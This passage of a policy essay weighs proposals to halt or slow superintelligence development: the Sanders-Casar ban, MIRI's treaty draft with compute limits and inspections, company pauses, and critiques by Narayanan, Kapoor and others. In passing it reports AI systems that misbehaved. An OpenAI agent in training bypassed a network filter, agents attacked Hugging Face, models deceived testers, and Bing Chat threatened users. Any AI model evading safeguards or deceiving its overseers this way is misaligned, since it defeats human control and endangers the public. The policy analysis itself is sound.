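The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has made this case for longer than almost anyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, starts from how developers make a model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what it will do in situations that weren't in its training. People can tolerate that in a weak system, because they can notice bad behavior and retrain it, but they can't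 count on noticing it in a system that plans and persuades better than they do. Hinton gave an example of such persuasion in an interview for JoongAng Ilbo's *'AI 대부'의 경고 "AI 거짓말, 인류는 알아챌 수 없다* (2023). When an adult asks a two-year-old whether he wants peas or broccoli, the child doesn't realize that he could refuse both.

The argument for a ban has three premises:

- Nobody can show how to control a system far more capable than people.
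- If people lose control of such a system, they may never get it back.
- Rules that take effect once the system exists would therefore come too late.

If all three are true, the only effective rule is one that stops developers from building the system until someone has shown that people can control it.

Some opponents deny that there is anything to control. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Amodei takes the danger seriously but believes that careful developers can build AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how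 he would find out that he was wrong. Amodei could reply that nobody has shown safe development to be impossible. The dispute is then over who bears the burden of proof, which Kelsey placed on the maker of thalidomide.

Other opponents expect failures to grow gradually, giving people time to react. Amodei's forecast partly fits this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like July's could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Humanity would recover from that, and few people would still call the danger a hoax. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from systems too weak to take over may not apply to one that can, so the first real test would be one that humanity could not recover from failing.

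Someone could also accept the whole account of the danger and still oppose a ban, arguing that only careful developers would obey it.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most far-reaching bill on the subject, and its definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary from September 3, 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill on September 23, the definition required a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to their press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Under both versions, a system also counts if it is capable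 of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The change was sensible because the original wording might have outlawed OpenAI's model Astra, which was released on the day of the first announcement. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work.

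The newer wording is still hard to apply. It doesn't specify whether to compare a system with an average adult, the best expert or a whole company of experts. A model might beat every chemist and still run a small shop badly, so whether it exceeds people in most domains depends on how finely a court divides human work. Whether a system could disempower humanity is even harder to establish, since nobody can safely test it directly. Officials would have to infer the answer from weaker evidence, and the developer's lawyers would dispute their reasoning.

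The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The examples in Roll Call include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. These characteristics are easier to test for than superintelligence itself. But models have already deceived the people testing them, so the ban could cover existing products if a single characteristic is enough.

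The rest of the bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public release. Major federal rules often take more than a year to write, so the pause could be long. But a president who wanted to end it could have the department issue weak rules quickly, which would make the pause short and useless.

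Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business. Unlike damages, these penalties would apply before anyone was hurt.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But the article gives the bill little chance of passing Congress, and even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on this risk, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". The Associated Press reports that 64% of Americans said in an AP-NORC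 poll in September that AI was developing too fast, but this doesn't show that they would vote for a ban.

### A ban until conditions are met

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that governments could later lift. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the text of a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes the two conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did Stuart Russell, who said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

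Hinton took the same position in an interview with *The Times* in September 2026. According to Kommersant's *«Крестный отец» ИИ считает его способным уничтожить человечество*, he said that governments should prohibit superintelligence and that people would be fools to develop it now, because scientists don't agree that it can be done safely. This is compatible with his call for a regulator like the FDA, since the ban would cover systems smarter than people and the regulator would deal with the rest. His support for a ban goes further than his 2023 statement to JoongAng Ilbo that nobody could stop the development of superintelligence.

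These conditions are easier to defend than a permanent ban, because they don't assume the problem will never be solved. But somebody has to decide when scientists agree. If the consensus had to include Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible, it would never arrive, and the ban would be permanent in practice. LeCun might have declared the condition satisfied years ago. A statute would need to name a body to make the finding, specify what evidence it must consider, and protect its members from pressure by both companies and campaigners. The statement does none of this. It is a few lines long, which probably helped it gather signatures from people who would disagree about the details.

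### A slower pace

Amodei doesn't want a halt. In his September essay, he defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

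He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a badly aligned swarm would do. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits with government support, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian states.

His second essay, from November 30, makes more specific proposals. Developers would by law have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety research would be exempt. A regulator could also block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no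 values for the thresholds.

Anthropic has started with a trial wait of 14 days, which the mathematical statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds absurdly short. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but is offered a lower speed. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, roughly the time Amodei says he needs. These totals are upper limits on the delay, since developers could continue research with the previous model during each wait.

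The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* is compatible with several of these positions, because it asks only for the tools to control the pace. Dean Ball, a signatory quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wrote that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A signature therefore can't count as support for a halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. On this definition a ban is a very slow pace, and the disagreement is about how long to wait and what should end the wait.

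### How an international halt would work

MIRI has drafted the most detailed plan for a worldwide halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would carry out inspections.

The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Smaller runs, down to 10^22, would be legal but monitored. The 10^24 limit is a hundred times lower than the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act's duties begin, and by most estimates well below what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

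Members would also have to register their chips. MIRI's draft counts computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that does about 10^15 operations a second. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of these would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what it was doing. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s, running at their theoretical maximum without a break, would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape registration would be of little use for a forbidden training run. ControlAI's plan for a national regulator is looser. The regulator would license data centers above 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and make them check who their customers are.

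Limits on computation would not be enough for long. If training efficiency tripled every year, as in the FRONTIER Act example, then after a little over four years 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 10^26. The draft therefore forbids research that would make AI training more efficient or help people evade inspection. This ban has a precedent in American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. But governments employed most of the experts in that field, while AI researchers work in universities and companies all over the world, and many publish everything they find.

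If inspectors suspected a violation, they could demand access to the site. If a state refused, or went on with forbidden work, the others could respond with anything from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, an attack on the data center. States that had never joined would face the same response. Without this threat, the draft agreement could do little to stop a determined violator, but a mistaken accusation could start a war between nuclear powers.

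MIRI's drafters believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, though better methods could undermine it later. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

### What inspectors could see

Large-scale training is hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of its maximum speed, a typical rate, would take about a month to complete 10^26 operations. With cooling, it would draw around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and the electricity company knows how much power it uses.

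MIRI's limit is much harder to police in this way. A thousand of the same chips could complete 10^24 operations in a month while drawing only about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a mid-sized factory. Nobody could pick that out from a satellite, so inspectors would have to know where the chips were. An agency could count new chips as they left the factory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. But companies have already sold millions of chips, no complete register exists, and smugglers have moved restricted chips despite American export controls.

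Even in a registered data center, inspectors would need to distinguish training from ordinary use. Training one large model traditionally requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips while still allowing the center to serve customers. Such limits have become less reliable because much of a model's training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Most of the computation goes into producing those attempts, and from outside it looks much like serving customers.

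Research on better algorithms is hard to detect because a researcher can work one out on a whiteboard, test it on a few chips and carry it abroad in her head. Inspectors could interview researchers and encourage colleagues to report violations, but they could never be sure that nobody had made a discovery. An agreement could still work despite some undetected research, as long as exploiting that research required many chips. But each improvement would reduce the number of chips needed, so inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters.

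### The company pauses of 2026

Two leading developers have already stopped parts of their work. CNews' *«Крестный отец ИИ» призвал запретить сверхмощные нейросети* (2026) mentions that OpenAI suspended some of its research after the July attack. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it started on August 28. On September 20, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in its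 additional safeguards.

Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. In November it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued and that the company would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready in January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company is also holding back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

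These pauses show that a leading developer can stop. OpenAI halted valuable work within days, and investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for its delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

The companies' pauses are much weaker evidence about whether everyone could pause together. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and neither depended on a rival doing the same. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks without a main training run may also delay progress by less than six weeks, since researchers can use the time to plan a better run. The public has had to rely on the companies' own accounts for most of what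 it knows about the pauses.

In its June essay on automated AI research, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, Scientific American reports. Anthropic suggested the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under the 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. But missiles are large objects that inspectors can count. The treaty also ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a forbidden missile.

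### The race with China

A country that stopped alone might lose its lead to another. According to Freedom Bunker's account of his essay, Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six 60-day waits would use up even a 12-month lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. They might not be able to, since they have fewer advanced chips and learn a good deal from American models.

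Most supporters of a halt want an international one. The Sanders-Casar bill makes an international agreement against superintelligence a goal of US foreign policy, but its ban and pause would start in the US without waiting for China. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have said they would support slowing down if others did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. It is less clear whether Amodei would support a complete halt on those terms. In his second essay he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI as well as the danger from authoritarian states among his reasons. The blogger thezvi has asked him whether a pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party.

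A more radical reply is that nobody can win by building a system that nobody can control. Hinton made a version of this argument in 2023, when he predicted that Russia and China would cooperate against an AI takeover because no government wants to lose power to a machine. The logic is good, but it can only persuade governments that believe in the danger. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The two governments have since agreed to talk about AI safety, but that is far short of opening their data centers to each other.

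### Who would hold the brake

A halt needs an authority strong enough to stop the richest companies in the world, and critics ask who would restrain that authority. The French entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write the rules in their own favor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for a related reason. Amodei runs the company that is winning the AI race, and he was preparing to sell its shares to the public when he proposed a pace for AI development.

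The worry that a halt would favor incumbents is justified. If governments stopped all frontier training, the companies with the best models would keep selling them, and no competitor could overtake those companies. A legislature could reduce this advantage by taxing their profits during the halt or by requiring them to license their models to competitors. Amodei partly answers Karpf's objection by asking for a binding law and saying that self-regulation is not enough.

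The worry that a ban would give governments too much power is harder to answer. Under MIRI's draft, two states would lead a body with the right to inspect computers almost anywhere and to authorize force against countries that never signed. Supporters reply that an uncontrolled race also concentrates power, since the winner might hold a technology that no court or army could resist. That reply is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the world would have built a powerful surveillance system long before it was needed.

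### What delay would cost

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Casar replies that his bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Specialized systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, don't need to outperform people at everything. But if the largest benefits require the most capable systems, a halt would delay those benefits.

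A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year out of a little over 8 billion, or about 0.7%. If we assume, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, and count only people alive now, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to reduce it by about 15 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% could therefore justify a halt of less than a year and a half, even if it removed the risk completely, while someone who puts it at 25% could justify decades. Counting future generations would favor a much longer halt. In either case, a delay helps only if people use it to make superintelligence safer, and nobody can guarantee that they would succeed.

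### Hardware that accumulates during a halt

A long halt could also make it more dangerous to resume development. Suppose that during the halt, computing power per dollar doubles every two years and training methods triple in efficiency each year. After five years, the same budget would buy nearly six times as much computation, and each operation would achieve 243 times as much. A developer who resumed training with that budget would in effect have about 1,400 times the computing power, and might skip several generations of models that people would otherwise have studied one by one.

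The assumption about methods is probably too pessimistic for a halt that also restricts research, as MIRI's draft does. If methods did not improve at all, the increase would be only about sixfold. Chip makers would also have less reason to invest if nobody could train larger models, although demand for existing models would sustain some chip production. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a more direct remedy, a moratorium on building new AI data centers. A moratorium alone would still allow developers to train better models in existing centers.

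Governments could end an agreement gradually, raising the training limit in small steps and leaving time to study the models after each one. That would work only if governments chose when to end it. If the agreement collapsed in a dispute, as the missile treaty did, every developer could start training at once with whatever chips it had. Amodei's slower pace largely avoids this problem because developers would never stop training, but it would give researchers much less time to learn how to control what they were building.

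## Waiting for evidence while building government capacity and resilience

The approval regimes, audits and bans in the preceding chapters would bind developers soon, based on what people know now. Some writers would hold off on the strictest of these rules because they think governments will regulate better if they prepare first, because they think AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt, or because they distrust regulation in general. Few of them want governments to do nothing in the meantime.

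### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and build up the ability to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions. AI could bring changes as great as those of the industrial revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them. A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so a government that waits for the danger to become obvious will start too late.

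Collingridge advised governments to make decisions they could reverse. Winter and Bullock add a list of things to build first:

- reports from developers to a federal agency, published safety information and, once those work, independent audits;
- protection for employees who tell the government about a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law;
- secure channels for sharing information among agencies, companies and allied governments;
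- rules and definitions that an agency can update without a new statute;
- more government testing of models, a statute and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and support for independent testers;
- detailed but voluntary security standards to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights and research secrets;
- better pay and faster hiring for government experts, and perhaps a reserve corps of outsiders to call on in an emergency;
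- no preemption of state laws until Congress has decided what should replace them.

Most of this would take developers little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Definitions also need to be flexible. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. If an agency had been in charge of the definition, it could have changed it without a new bill from the legislature.

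The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should accept almost any expense in money and effort to carry it out. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the expense. This resembles the reasoning behind a ban, in which a small chance of an enormous harm outweighs a large and certain loss, but they avoid that conclusion by treating lost innovation differently from lost money. They point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so slowing it down could cause a catastrophe as well as avert one. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the overall risk while authoritarian states continued their research. Someone who thinks loss of control is much more likely than AI preventing some other disaster would not accept the argument about nuclear war and pandemics.

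They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. Scenarios such as a loss of control seem to call for quick executive action, but a president could turn the same powers against political enemies or an inconvenient company. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

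That caution is reasonable, but under this plan an agency with excellent staff and full reports could discover that a model was about to escape control and have no legal power to stop the developer. Congress would then have to act, and Winter and Bullock cite its slowness as an argument against preemption, noting that it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They mention a possible remedy, the if-then rule, which takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Before a crisis, Congress could decide what finding would let an agency suspend a model and what hearing the developer would get. But Winter and Bullock don't propose a trigger for loss of control, and agreeing on one would revive much of the dispute that their strategy was meant to postpone.

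Another objection is that officials with more power to regulate will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise them, and that testing models or hiring engineers gives officials little power to abuse. They also argue that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so its supporters should back these measures while they campaign for it. The inspectors MIRI proposes would need training and information, which these measures could help provide.

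### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more skeptical about the danger itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They argue that a new ability changes the economy only after companies have built products around it, reorganized their work and dealt with regulators. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimates that this will take decades.

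Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption to expose dangerous systems early. Before an organization lets an AI system make important decisions, the system has to perform well on less important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They recognize that a model might behave well until it gained power, but they call deception an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help.

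This reasoning applies best to powers that people choose to give a system, and less well to powers that a system takes without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and no customer had decided to trust them with anything. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that a human attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. The same is true of a model that acts without authorization.

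Their main defense, which doesn't depend on slow adoption, is to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals, schools and power companies would use AI to find weaknesses in their own computers. Suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully. Governments would pay for early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and require reports of harmful events. These measures would help against a criminal, a terrorist or a misaligned model, so legislators could adopt them without agreeing on which threat is greatest.

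Computer security gives this view some support. For years, programs that anyone can download have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws in software. Attackers use these programs, but defenders have also gained a great deal from them and have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down some of the world's largest websites.

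Resilience can't help humanity recover from extinction, but it can make extinction less likely by blocking an earlier step. For example, a model trying to spread across the internet could break into fewer computers if their owners had patched the security flaws. Nobody knows whether that would stop a system much better at hacking than its opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the question by doubting that such a system is coming.

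They acknowledge that one group of their recommendations could make a loss of control worse. They favor competition among developers, including the open release of models, because it prevents a few companies or governments from gaining too much power. If superintelligent AI turned out to be possible, open release would make it harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so open release is much less reversible than the rest of their program.

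### The case against restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to limit powerful AI to a few actors through licenses, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that knowledge of how to train models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become stricter each year to have the same effect. Everyone would also depend on a handful of models with the same flaws, and a single theft of model weights could defeat the restrictions.

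The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but challenged them on safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He thought AI's risks were different because even developers don't know in advance what a new model will be able to do, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products.

In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan called such action "extraordinary" and gave three signs of it: it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, it limits the freedom of people who would not themselves cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger its justification must be. The second sign fits misuse, where a criminal causes the harm with a company's tool, much better than loss of control, where the developer's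 own system causes the harm and a rule for developers would therefore fall on the party responsible.

Their historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. Courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The early restrictions would have done lasting damage if they had succeeded. The example is a good warning about government judgment, but the officials who relaxed those controls could watch the results and tighten them again.

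Kapoor and Narayanan say open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain months at most. They accept that this time could be useful if defenders used it to repair their systems. They also admit that the federal government has done little to make society resilient, even on measures with wide support. Such work is hard for the government because it requires money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Their program therefore needs much of the same state capacity as Winter and Bullock's.

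### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The first chapter quoted Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go very badly. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should give such numbers no weight. They see two sound ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules and the deck. AI researchers have neither a set of similar past events nor an exact model of how a catastrophe would happen, so their estimates are personal judgments, which often differ by a factor of ten or more.

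The consequences are just as hard to quantify. Nobody can reliably estimate what benefits a restriction would sacrifice, or even whether it would make catastrophe more or less likely. People also disagree about how bad extinction would be, depending on whether they count only people now alive or everyone who might ever live. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

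They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk might turn out to be zero once more is known, not that it is far-fetched. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war isn't a speculative risk in this sense, because its chance depends on how history unfolds, and more observation is unlikely to resolve it.

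The criticism of the numbers is largely right. A quarter, 10% and 1% are all opinions, and surveys of AI researchers show how much such estimates depend on how the question is asked. But low estimates are as hard to justify as high ones. In the asteroid comparison, astronomers knew which measurements would show whether the asteroid would hit the Earth, and they could make them safely. AI researchers haven't agreed on an equivalent measurement for loss of control.

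Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies by whether people with different values can accept them and whether they do little harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, rather than by weighing probabilities. This is sensible when such a policy exists. It gives much less guidance if the only effective measure is expensive, because a legislature that rejects the measure relies on a controversial belief, as does one that adopts it.

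### The harm that hasty rules can do

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for less regulation, makes a more general case in *Rules for Robots*, from around 2023. It borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, who used it to describe rules that officials impose before they understand the problem or know whether there is one.

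The institute wants legislators to follow four steps that American agencies are already supposed to follow: demonstrate that a problem exists, define the result they want, list the alternatives and rank them. Demonstrating a problem takes more than a few alarming examples, because the fault should be substantial and usually systemic. Legislators must also find its cause, or they will keep treating its effects. Sometimes existing regulation is the cause, as when licensing rules keep newcomers out of a trade and leave customers with less choice.

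Winter and Bullock, who want far more preparation than the institute, give some of the best examples of the harm regulation can do. Strict regulation made nuclear power expensive, and they think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more reactors could have prevented. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, but the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. Regulatory systems are also hard to change once companies and officials have built routines around them. An early mistake about AI could therefore last for years, and its victims would be hard to identify, like patients who die waiting for a drug to be approved.

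These examples show that precaution can kill, which its supporters sometimes forget, but not that it usually does. Thalidomide is a strong example in favor of precaution. The institute's first step is also very hard to satisfy for an event without precedent. A developer could dismiss any number of near misses as isolated examples until a disaster happened. *Rules for Robots* partly allows for this. It accepts that existential risks deserve careful evaluation and may need more aggressive solutions than other AI risks, once someone has shown that the danger is large enough.

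Until then, it puts considerable trust in companies' own efforts. One of its examples was OpenAI's Superalignment project, to which the company had promised 20% of its computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

### When the industry controls the evidence

Governments that wait for evidence need someone to produce it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the companies facing regulation control too much of this evidence, so a high standard of proof can delay action indefinitely.

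In 2023, Microsoft's assistant Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could learn little from it. AI developers, like other companies, also have a legal reason to avoid investigating dangers thoroughly and writing down what they find, because the records may be used against them in court. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a possible defect may later help someone who sues, and Ford lost a case over its Pinto car partly because of its own records.

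The evidence is also biased for reasons other than secrecy. Researchers study what they can measure, and many of AI's effects on society are hard to measure in a laboratory. Large technology companies employ or fund many of the researchers. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful flights helped persuade engineers to neglect the warnings before it exploded on its tenth flight in 1986.

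Casper and colleagues compare the resulting demand for more proof with the methods of the tobacco and oil industries, which stressed scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They direct some of this criticism at Bommasani and colleagues, whose later report influenced California's disclosure law. In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani and 16 others, including Narayanan, wrote that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had industry affiliations the article didn't list. The group later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but without naming them. Leaving out the affiliations was a serious omission in an article about policy, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

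The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. By July 2025, Bommasani and colleagues were giving the same warning about those industries and saying that governments should act while the evidence was still incomplete. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, and the disclosure, incident reports and protection for outside researchers discussed in the chapter on safety plans. Such researchers may have to break a model's safeguards to study them, and can lose their accounts for doing so. Bommasani and colleagues placed loss of control among the risks with partial and possibly growing evidence, and took the disagreement among experts as a reason to gather more evidence.

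Casper and colleagues want much the same things. Their 15 goals include registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also want courts to be able to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its rivals, so that careless documentation would make a company look bad in a lawsuit. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals, and the United States had met one by having a government institute for AI safety.

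Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them document their tests. Substantive regulation limits what they may do with their systems. Ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules reduce it. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. Bommasani and colleagues hold a similar view on this point, and neither group says how much evidence would justify a ban or a licensing requirement.

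The two groups differ more clearly over compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues warned against relying on them absolutely, since computation is a poor measure of danger. Casper and colleagues think this flaw matters little when crossing a threshold only triggers paperwork, since at worst some of that paperwork is unnecessary.

Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the extra danger that AI adds to existing technologies such as search engines. This test is useful for misuse, because terrorists can already find instructions online and researchers can ask how much more a chatbot helps them. Loss of control has no such baseline, because search engines don't act to avoid being switched off.

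### A simple model of waiting

Arithmetic can show what the dispute over waiting depends on. Let *C* be the cost of a rule, including the benefits of AI that people lose because of it. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *q* the chance that a real danger causes harm during one period of waiting, and *H* the size of that harm. A government that acts now incurs *C* whether or not the danger is real.

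If the government waits, there are three possible outcomes. The danger may be unreal, in which case the government pays nothing. It may be real and strike during the wait, with probability *pq*, and cost *H*. Or it may be real but not strike yet, with probability *p*(1 − *q*), in which case the evidence arrives and the government adopts the rule at cost *C*. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

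*pqH* + *p*(1 − *q*)*C*.

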